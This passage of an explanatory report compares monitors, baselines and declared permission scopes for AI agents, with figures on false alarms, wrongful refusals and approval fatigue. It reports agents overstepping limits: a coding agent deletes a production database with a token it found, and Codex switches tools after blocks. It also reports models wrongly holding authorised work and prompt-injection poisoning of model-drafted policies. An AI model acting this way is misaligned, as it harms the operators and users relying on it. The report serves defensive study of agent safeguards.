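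*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy slots affect the times it offers. In two runs the free slots are the same, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential interview in the second, and the assistant offers a different time in each. Either offer would be acceptable alone, so a monitor that sees only one run could catch the leak only by flagging a run that complies. A monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm therefore catches no leaks of this kind, however good its model is.

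Pandey and colleagues also gave the runs to nine language models, one action at a time. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked three, about as often as it blocked harmless controls. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and one flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. There is less evidence that agents leak this way unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 80 test episodes, so its rate in that test is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

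### Tighter arguments and running totals

The refund rule was arguably too loose. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that authorises the exact values a task implies, such as an account number and an amount. Any other call opens a dialog with the user. For the support agent, "up to $50" would become "$30 for this order". But exact values don't help if they come from the wrong source. If the system takes the recipient from the ticket, it will still pay the wrong claimant. A rule that sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order would return the money to the real buyer without anyone having to judge who the claimant is.

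Harm can build up over several permitted calls, and keeping a running total guards against this. In 22 of 60 runs in a test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent running on Qwen3-30B disclosed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to. Checking each action against the declared purpose made no measurable difference (20 of 60 runs). A cap on cumulative disclosure reduced the number to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

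A cap on refunds is harder to set because it has to leave room for ordinary work. At 8 refunds an hour and $30 each, the support agent pays out $1,920 in an eight-hour day. A daily cap of $2,500 would stop a runaway loop, but on an average day people who aren't owed refunds could still take $580 before reaching the cap. A separate cap for each order would stop the loop much earlier.

Some harmful combinations of actions take too few steps for a cap to stop them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to add a software dependency and to edit a configuration file, and opens a network path by doing both. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the state that the two steps produce together.

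### Information flow, effects and approval

When a monitor can't enforce a policy exactly, it can enforce a stricter one. Schneider describes a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether a read has happened. The rule keeps the file's contents from leaking through later messages, but it also blocks all the harmless ones.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) proposes a more selective check called Sentinel. It keeps a graph of an organisation's people, documents and projects, including who may see what. Before an action takes effect, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the graph and tests the result against seven rules. For example, an agent might read a partner briefing and then a confidential quarterly report, and try to email a summary to the partner. Sentinel allows both reads and blocks the email.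 It is still somewhat cautious, because it treats everything the agent has read in the session as a source of the email.

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, tested Sentinel on requests that users made in good faith but that broke a rule the agent couldn't see. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder also contains a planning document meant only for HR and management. Five models each broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. Their prompt told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these numbers. Sentinel blocked 267 of 304 violations with five false alarms, while a simple filter that searched the visible text for suspicious terms caught about 40%. But Sentinel had a complete record of the fictional organisation, which a real company would have to build and keep current.

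The same kind of check could compare a refund's recipient with the order's buyer. Exaggerated severity is harder to detect, because the check needs a source for the incident's true severity other than the agent that reports it, and Kanchi does not solve that problem.

A company can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can reverse. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend asking for approval at the point where effects become shared or irreversible, and never assuming it when the operator is unavailable. Approval should also be narrow, because under the broadest policy that *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines, approving an operation once can authorise later calls to it with other arguments and on other resources. Even with a fresh approval, the reviewer may lack the information needed to catch a mistake. A reviewer who sees "refund $30 to customer 310" has no more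 information than the monitor about who bought the lamp.

### Where a baseline helps

A baseline can catch harm within the scope when the harm changes the volume or order of calls, as ten refunds to one customer would. A few refunds to the wrong claimants may not change either enough to be flagged. For example, the baseline for the share of tickets ending in a refund has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06. In an otherwise average hour of 40 tickets, one wrong refund raises the share to 0.225, a *z*-score of 0.4. Seven wrong refunds raise the *z*-score to 2.9, still below the threshold of 3, and at $50 each they cost the company $350.

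Kanchi didn't test a baseline, but one would probably have missed the exaggerated severities too, because raising an incident's severity is a normal part of the job and no group of 40 defended episodes contained more than two exaggerations. Using the declared scope as the standard of normal behaviour doesn't help either. In August 2026 a vendor reported, in a self-published test of its own monitor, that declaring an agent's tools removed every false alarm but also every detection, because all the harmful sequences used declared tools.

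Baselines have one advantage over checks of single runs because they draw on many sessions. An analyst with the same records could compare refunds for similar complaints and find that older customers receive less. But an ordinary baseline compares each new session with the agent's own past behaviour, so it would miss the difference if the agent had paid older customers less from the start.

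## How many false alarms and wrongful refusals does each produce?

A baseline draws on many sessions, so it has many chances to be wrong. When harmful sessions are rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows this for computer networks, and the same arithmetic applies to agents.

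The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of sessions that are harmful. If a detector flags a share *r* of harmful sessions and a share *f* of harmless ones, its precision (the share of its alerts that are real) is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are real. Catching all ten harmful sessions would add only one real alert. For half of its alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

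Axelsson's example is a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alerts are real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

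All the anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for that network, though the evidence was thin, coming from two tools in one study. A statistical model of programs' system calls, based on the same idea as Forrest and colleagues' database, came close to the required rate. This fits the view that baselines work best on programs with a narrow job.

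The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions were harmful, the same detector would raise 900 real alerts and 990 false ones. Agents may well misbehave more often than intruders break in, but Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% does not measure the rate in everyday work.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is costly and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. A second alert, if it were independent of the first, would raise the chance that the session is harmful from 0.9% to about 45%. But false alarms often share a cause. For example, the busy day after a holiday could set off the support company's refund monitor every hour. Waiting also gives a harmful session time to do more damage.

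### What an F1 score hides

Researchers often test detectors on data in which harmful cases are common, and a high F1 score on such data is a poor guide to precision in use. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested detectors on 75 descriptions of login activity, 51 of them anomalous. The best detector, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, caught 45 of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 2 of the 24 normal cases (8.3%), for an F1 score of 0.918. If 10 of 100,000 sessions were harmful, the same rates would produce about 9 real alerts and 8,300 false ones, and the F1 score would be 0.002.

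Twenty-four normal cases are also too few to measure a false-positive rate. Two false alarms in 24 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 27%. Another detector in the same test flagged none of the normal cases, but its true rate could still be as high as 12%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.009%, a company would need about 33,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms, whereas the TraceAegis tests probably used 300 per scenario.

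### Coding agents that look like attackers

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, presents data from seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines, where Sophos software blocks behaviour typical of human attackers. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered many of the blocking rules. Of the blocks that agents caused, counted by machine, 56.2% came from rules against stealing credentials and 28.8% from rules against running suspicious code. Sophos doesn't report how many actions the agents took in total, so its data can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

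The credential rule that fired most often looks for programs that decrypt login data stored by a web browser. In one case, Claude Code triggered it while using an add-on to automate a browser, activity that Sophos considers almost certainly benign. Another rule, more than five years old, targets a way of disguising commands in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, but agents now format ordinary commands in a similar way. Codex also triggered blocks when it tried to download Python from the official website with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. After several blocks over ten minutes, it switched to a second such utility, which another rule also blocked.

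Sophos argues that some of these alerts are justified and that the rules behind them should keep firing, because reading stored passwords is risky whether a person or an agent does it. These rules are based on attackers' behaviour rather than the agents' own history. A baseline learned from coding agents might treat decrypting browser data as normal, which would reduce false alarms but also make it harder to notice an agent stealing passwords.

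*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured false alarms directly, but it tested whether software can detect an unapproved agent, not whether an agent is doing harm. One of its two behavioural rules flags any program that holds an encrypted web connection and runs a command shell. The other applies only to script interpreters and similar programs. Each rule flagged 4 of 9 benign workloads.

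Three of those four were scripts the researchers built to behave exactly like agents while contacting a service unrelated to AI. The rules flagged only one of five ordinary developer tasks, installing a package with npm. The figure of 4 in 9 is therefore not an estimate for everyday work, and the whole test used 12 synthetic agents on one workstation. Still, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop on that machine. A detector that also checked whether the remote service was an AI provider flagged none of the nine workloads, but only after its developers corrected an earlier version that had flagged one.

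### Refusals of work the task needed

When a scope check wrongly refuses a call, the call does not run, and the agent has to find another way or stop. In tests, task success held steady with Progent on AgentDojo, while Uppala's proxy raised it for one model and lowered it for another. The permission dialogs in *Beyond OAuth* may interrupt a legitimate task without ending it, for example when the agent submits the task before looking up the values the task refers to.

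The best figures from real use concern Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which a language model approves or blocks risky tool calls in place of the user. The model applies written rules about what to block but also judges what the user intended, so auto mode is neither a pure scope check nor a baseline. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. Adding a second stage, which reasons about the calls the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it also raised the share that auto mode let through from 6.6% to 17%.

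If 0.4% of such calls are wrongly blocked and errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 of them has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous and the system catches 83% of those, 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A company couldn't investigate alerts that were wrong that often, but it may be able to tolerate such blocks, because each usually requires only a retry. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user.

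A count of refusals doesn't show whether they were right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a refusal, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But the figure would be the same if most of those refusals were mistakes.

### Models that hold back authorised work

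A model can also refuse or delay authorised work even without a monitor. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to act, with the evidence available at that moment. The correct answer was to proceed in 56 and to hold in 50. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the actions they should have held.

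In one scenario, an agent is about to send a single debt notice for 2,840 Australian dollars. Signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. The case resembles Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully calculated welfare debts from averaged income. Of the 30 combinations, 24 held the notice. All 30 held a credit limit increase that had passed signed fairness checks.

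The models' caution may be partly due to their instructions. The prompt told them to ask when an action was materially risky, and gave "external", "sensitive" and "costly" among its examples. A debt notice is arguably all of these, and Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings. Wrongful holds rose to 41.1% when the majority view of three independent raters replaced the benchmark's own labels. They fell to 19.4% when the analysis left out 17 scenarios to which the test software had added a risk flag. In both versions, wrongful holds remained far more common than wrongful approvals.

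*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a different balance of errors from SteerBench-Work. Three computer-science students labelled 156 scenarios, and ten models then chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models failed to act in 19.4% to 29.0% of cases where most of the students would have let them, and acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of cases where most of the students would not. The results probably differ because SteerBench-Work includes evidence that settles whether the action is authorised, while DelegationBench often leaves this ambiguous.

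Models also stopped to ask the user much less often when they had to do the work themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and the rate fell for all ten models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways, but SteerBench-Work's 28.1% may overstate how often working agents hold back.

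Written rules removed most of the hesitation. Three models given an explicit policy that determined the right answer had balanced accuracies of 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. This favours declared scopes, provided they cover what people want.

People may want more than they ask for. In 12 of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent proposed something the user had not requested, such as moving a meeting when the user had only asked to hear about conflicts. The models were far less willing to act in these scenarios than in matched ones with an explicit request, but in 8 of the 12, most of the students would have let the agent go ahead. A scope drafted strictly from the user's words would refuse all 12, including those 8.

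### How routine approval weakens the check

Many systems ask a person to approve any call that the rules don't already allow. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to its later announcement. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

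An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the testing software replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which it did not run. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

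Anthropic published these results in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. The decline fits what Axelsson expected of operators who see too many false alarms. Permission prompts have low precision, like any other alert about a rare event, and each harmless prompt gives the user another reason to think that approving is safe.

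Users may consider requests more carefully when an agent asks less often and about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What each error costs

The two safeguards' errors fall on different people and last for different lengths of time.

| What happens | Cost | Delay | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
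| Staff investigate a false alarm | Staff time | None for the task, unless they pause the agent | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Staff ignore a real alert | The full harm | The harm continues until someone notices | Often not |
| A wrongful refusal stalls a task | A waiting customer and a colleague's time | Seconds for a retry, hours if a person must step in | Usually, unless a deadline passes |
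| The company widens the scope to stop complaints | Nothing at first | None | The rule, yes; harm done under it, often not |

Suppose each of the 1,009 alerts in the example with 10 harmful sessions in 100,000 takes ten minutes to investigate. Finding the nine harmful sessions would then take 168 hours, or nearly 19 hours each. At $60 an hour, each one costs about $1,120 to find. That is far too much to spend catching a wrong refund of $50, but cheap if it stops someone from copying the customer database. The company could therefore investigate alerts about serious actions and ignore those about small payments.

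If a scope wrongly stops 0.5% of those sessions and a colleague needs ten minutes to finish each one, the 500 stalled tickets take about 83 hours, roughly half as long as the alerts. They may seem worse than false alarms because each one keeps a customer waiting, whereas a false alarm doesn't affect the customer. The company can also see which rule caused the refusal and correct it. Investigating a false alarm often leaves the baseline unchanged, so the same harmless behaviour can raise another alert the next day.

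Trying to reduce false alarms or wrongful refusals can remove the protection. Staff who receive too many false alarms may raise the alert threshold or stop reading alerts, and users who meet too many refusals or prompts widen the permission scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says users do this because the tool asks by default before every file change and shell command, so they can't start a large task and walk away. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands. Many of these rules permitted almost anything, for example by allowing every Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

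A wider scope applies to every later task, including those nobody had complained about. If the support company raises its refund limit from $50 to $500 because the agent couldn't refund one customer's $200 chair, the monitor will also allow a $500 refund to the wrong claimant, and there will be no refusal to alert anyone. Auto mode suspends the broadest user-written permission rules while it is running, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

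## Who writes the scope, and how tight can it be?

Raising an agent's refund limit to cover one chair also raises it for every later ticket, because the limit is set for the agent's role rather than for the task. The main practical objection to declared scopes is that a scope written for the role allows far more than a single task needs, while one written for the task is out of date by the next ticket. Kanchi's distinction between permission and assignment rests on the same mismatch between role and task.

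Permission scopes are harder to write for general-purpose agents than for phone apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program, only a request in ordinary language that can change at any time. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The tightest policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and denies it everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. Wiping the agent's context and drafting a new policy is secure, but the agent loses the information it has gathered. Keeping the context avoids that loss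 but exposes the drafting of the new policy to text that an outsider may have written.

Even a careful reading of the request may not show which permissions an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority, because the agent may learn which file or tool it needs only after seeing intermediate results. The first grant has to let the agent search for what it needs and still limit what it can do with what it finds.

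### Is least privilege for each task attainable?

According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), organisations rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and agents work through access controls that were built for people and services. A stronger claim is that nobody could achieve it task by task at scale. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a modest number of permissions produces an explosion of combinations. Twenty permissions that can each be on or off allow 2²⁰ grants, over a million. A person who needed two minutes to write each scope would also fall behind, because the support agent handles 40 tickets an hour and their scopes would take 80 minutes to write.

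Sometimes there is no single tightest scope to write. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of operations that permission *s* allows. A grant *F*, which is a set of permissions, then allows

*A*(*F*) = ⋃ *M*(*s*), taken over every *s* in *F*.

The grant is sufficient for a task *T*, which is a set of operations, if it allows every operation in the task (*T* ⊆ *A*(*F*)). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only some of the same operations. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, searched for minimal grants in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had more than one minimal grant, as did 3.2% of the main set of Google tasks. For example, an agent needs one of two permissions to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.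 One allows 286 methods across 10 services, including writes to BigQuery, and the other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. Neither permission covers everything the other does, so the choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or disclosure.

Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates in real work may differ. Whatever those rates are, the agent in the BigQuery example has one narrow job but gets hundreds of methods whichever permission the company picks, so its scope can't be tight. Only a monitor that checks each call can restrict the agent further.

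Supporters of task-specific grants reply that the excess comes from how services define permissions. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, relies on scopes that each service fixes in advance. *Beyond OAuth* points out that no fixed scope can express a request to move a quarter of one account's balance to another bank. Its PAuth system treats the task as the authorisation and is meant to leave no permission in place after the task ends.

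*Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses access that outlasts the step it was needed for. In its example, a coding agent has to carry a change from one source file to another. The paper's monitor, Portico, gives the agent access to the second file for that step and withdraws it afterwards, whereas a static list could leave the file open for the whole run. The agent can request access only to files that a rule already covers.

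Short-lived grants still need a check on each action, because an agent with a ten-minute refund token can issue wrong refunds until the token expires. *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, ties brief tokens to an approved task. It acknowledges that these tokens do not evaluate individual actions, and that an agent taking consequential actions needs a second layer that does.

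Whether anyone can achieve least privilege for each task depends largely on how alike the tasks are. The support company needs one template with blanks for the ticket and the customer. Its helpdesk software can fill them in from its own records when it assigns a ticket, and cancel the grant when the ticket closes, so nobody has to write 40 scopes an hour. The template still allows a $50 refund on a ticket that contains only a question. To remove that permission, a person or a model would have to read the ticket first. The pessimists have a much better case when an assistant's tasks have no common form, because then a person or a model has to read every task before granting permissions.

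### Four possible authors

A scope can come from a tool's developer, an administrator, a language model or a log of the agent's past behaviour.

| Author | Information available | Typical error | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through a tool manifest | What the tool can do | Allows for every customer's use of the tool | The company that installs it |
| Administrator, through roles and access tokens | The organisation's rules and who does which job | Grants all that the role might need and leaves it in place | Security staff or auditors |
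| Language model that reads the task | The wording of the request | Leaves out needed permissions and adds needless ones | The user, if the system asks |
| The agent's own history | What the agent did while software was recording | Leaves out rare duties and keeps bad habits | Whoever signs the draft |

Tool developers know their own products best. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, in which a provider signs a versioned definition of each tool, including the permissions it requires. The developer of the refund tool can declare in a manifest that the tool moves money, but doesn't know which of the support company's customers are owed refunds.

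The developer of a whole application can write a more exact scope. *AgentCap* (2026) protects the agents in AgentDojo with a catalogue that ties every tool to an action, a resource and a fixed set of purposes. The catalogue was the same for clean tasks and attacks, and was not adjusted after the results were seen. *LEANGUARD* (2026) includes a policy for a simulated retailer that is close to what the support company needs. The agent can process a return only if the customer has proved their identity, owns the order and has confirmed the change, and the agent has checked that the order has arrived. The ownership rule would stop the refund to the wrong claimant. A company has to write rules like these once for each line of business, and its staff can read and correct them.

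Administrators know who does which job, but they have to choose from the permissions that vendors offer, and the vendors' labels can be a poor guide to how much access each permission gives. Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4. Xu found two permissions rated 4 that were each sufficient for the same task, but one reached 355 endpoints (the addresses where a program requests operations) and the other only 11. The ratings alone would give an administrator no reason to choose the narrower one.

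Administrators also can't easily predict how much a tight policy will hamper an agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under several levels of the security controls that companies impose, such as read-only file systems and restricted network access. The effects on performance and cost varied by model, so a policy that suits one model may hamper its replacement.

### Scopes that a language model writes

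A language model can read every request, which no administrator has time to do. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested how well models turn a request into a scope. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks for agents that work in a terminal. Before work starts, the model receives the instruction and the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Test programs check whether the task can still succeed under the policy and whether an attack can succeed under it.

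A good policy has to be both *sufficient* and *tight*. If *T* is what the task needs and *A*(*P*) is what policy *P* allows, the two kinds of error are

omitted = *T* \ *A*(*P*) and excess = *A*(*P*) \ *T*,

where the backslash means "without". Suppose a ticket requires the support agent to read the ticket, read the customer's record and issue a refund. A draft that allows reading the ticket, refunding and deleting records omits one permission and has one in excess. Making the model stricter could remove the deletion but would not restore the missing record, and making it more lenient could do the reverse.

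Yan and colleagues found that frontier models often write policies that grant too much in some places and too little in others. More reasoning did not help, because each model became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either granting too much or writing policies so tight that tasks failed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites the result as evidence that authority is not a single quantity that someone can raise or lower.

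Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might access, then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to write overly tight policies, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. However, the method still fixes the policy before the work begins. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) argues that a command's meaning depends on its arguments, the current state of the system and the command's actual effects, so a list of files provides only limited control.

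El Helou and colleagues at Cisco use a model to judge tools one at a time. A trusted proxy records the user's request and passes it to the server that issues access tokens. When the agent asks for a tool, the server compares the tool with the request and issues a token only if they match. The team tried two comparison methods, both using GPT-4o. In one, the model describes the ideal tool for the task, and the server approves the requested tool if its description is the closest match and similar enough. In the other, the model decides whether the tool suits the task.

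To test this, they took 12 public servers that supply tools to agents and had GPT-4o write tasks that need one, two or three tools, 1,056 of each. They then simulated requests for right and wrong tools. Four-fifths of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right tool, and the rest came from another. They call this dataset ASTRA, and also ran the test on tasks from Toucan, an existing collection. In the results for the second method, recall is the share of needed tools that were approved, and precision is the share of approved tools that the task needed.

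| Tools needed | ASTRA recall | ASTRA precision | Toucan recall | Toucan precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The first method was far stricter. On ASTRA's single-tool tasks it had a precision of 0.99 but approved only 55% of the needed tools.

An agent that needs three tools must get all three approved. If approvals were independent, that would happen in 0.57³, or 19%, of the three-tool ASTRA tasks, and the other 81% would lack at least one tool. This is close to the false-negative rate of 0.78 that El Helou and colleagues report for the combined effect of the decisions. On Toucan the same calculation gives 36%. They attribute the gap in recall to wording, because Toucan's tasks often list the actions while ASTRA's only imply them. Users seldom list actions, so the ASTRA figures may be the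 better guide.

The scores also imply that the server approved roughly 13% of the wrong tools in ASTRA's three-tool tasks. The researchers picked those tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose more plausible ones. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but AuthBench suggests that the problem remains.

Models seem to choose well from a list of ready-made grants. Xu offered six frontier models pools of sufficient grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Training may help models draft grants. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent reviewing a disputed boundary divided the work among three helpers. A model trained to assign permissions gave the helpers access to fewer tools and less of the workspace than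 the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded.

Someone also has to review the draft. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends translating instructions into a structured permission language with a version history, so that people can audit what the model wrote. *MasDrift* (2026) has a separate model write exactly one rule for every tool, which at least lets a reviewer see each tool's rule, including refusals. But the reviewer is often the user, and users approve nearly every permission prompt they see.

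### When the drafting model reads untrusted text

Someone can mislead a drafting model into writing a bad policy. Conseca, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, derives policies only from context its operators have designated as trusted. That rule becomes difficult to keep in long sessions. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could finish only 12% of later tasks under a policy frozen at the user's first request, compared with 68% when Progent drafted a new policy for each request, but each new draft gives outside text another chance to reach the drafting model.

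The route they studied is *compaction*, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a model-written summary when the conversation nears the model's length limit. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, so it may then base its policy on a summary that mixes the user's words with text from documents.

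In one test, the user had already stated whom to pay, and a notice from an attacker gave a different account number as plain information. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from a frontier model's summary, its policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-drafting setup and 59% with another. The policy never allowed this when Progent worked from the user's own words. The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged suspicious instructions, but an account number in a notice doesn't look suspicious.

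Fei and colleagues prove that better models can't fully solve this. Let *p_L* be the probability that the policy accepts an account number from a genuine record, and *p_A* the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part, then

*p_L* − *p_A* ≤ TV(*P_L*, *P_A*).

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a policy that accepts 90% of genuine records will also accept at least 80% of forged ones.

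To fix this, they give the drafting model only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and preserves word for word. The agent still reads the summary. With this change, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo. The change does not help when the user relies on a document for the account number, as in "pay the attached invoice". In that case, the software has to authenticate the document's source.

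If the support company has a model draft the scope from a claimant's ticket, the claimant helps decide what the agent may do for them. The company can avoid this by using the template, which needs no drafting model, and treating the ticket's text only as information.

### Scopes drawn from logs

A company can also have software draft the scope from what the agent has already done. Niels Provos described this method for ordinary programs in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003). His tool, Systrace, can record the system calls a program makes during a training session and turn them into a policy, or build the policy by prompting the user while the program runs. It then blocks any operation the policy does not explicitly permit. Cloud providers offer similar tools, such as Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, which drafts permissions for a role from up to 90 days of access logs.

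Tools for AI agents now do the same. Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, the documentation for a security product, describes a certificate that lists the tools an agent may call, the data it may access and the destinations it may reach. The software usually drafts the certificate from recent traffic, a person edits and signs it, and the software then flags departures from it. *Baseline Configuration*, the guide to Scope Drift Monitor, provides a script that builds a list of allowed data sources from an agent's audit log, using seven days of history in its example. The script activates the list immediately, although the guide advises reviewing it first to remove unexpected or one-time access.

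A scope drafted from an agent's history permits what the agent did before the day of drafting, and the scope check takes no account of anything it does afterwards. Such a scope is much like a frozen baseline, except that a person can read it, change it and take responsibility for it.

Suppose the support agent uses its export function only in January, to send each business customer the past year's purchases for their tax return. In June the company drafts a scope from seven days of logs. The draft leaves out the export, so the monitor blocks it for every customer the following January. The same logs show the agent reading unconnected customers' records hundreds of times, so the draft permits that, just as a contaminated baseline would treat it as normal.

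If the export takes one day a year, a seven-day log from a random time of year has about a 2% chance (7 in 365) of including it, and a 90-day log has about a 25% chance. Only a full year of logs is certain to include the export, but those logs would also include anything the agent did wrong that year.

Human review only partly corrects these errors, because a reviewer can strike out a bad entry in the draft but has to remember a duty that is missing from it. The advice to remove one-time access makes the export even more likely to be left out. Even if the log covered that day in January, the export would look like a stray event, while the browsing would look like part of the job.

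When the refusals start in January, someone will ask for the export to be added. In Scope Drift Monitor, an approved request adds the resource to the allowed list, where it stays until somebody removes it. The agent could then export customers' purchases all year, although it needs to do so on only one day. If a quarterly review removed the permission as unused, the export would fail again the next January. A grant that opens on a set date and closes when the export is finished would avoid both problems. But a person who knows about tax returns has to write it, because the June logs don't show why the export is needed.

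## Recent incidents, and how organisations combine the two

Agents with more permissions than their jobs required have already caused damage outside simulations. Published accounts of four incidents from 2026 describe what boundary each agent faced, whether anything enforced it, and who noticed when the agent crossed it. In three of the four, an AI developer or a government institute was testing agents without some of their usual safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents go wrong. Nobody has rerun the incidents with a different safeguard, so any claim about what would have prevented them is untested.

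### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took one call and nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

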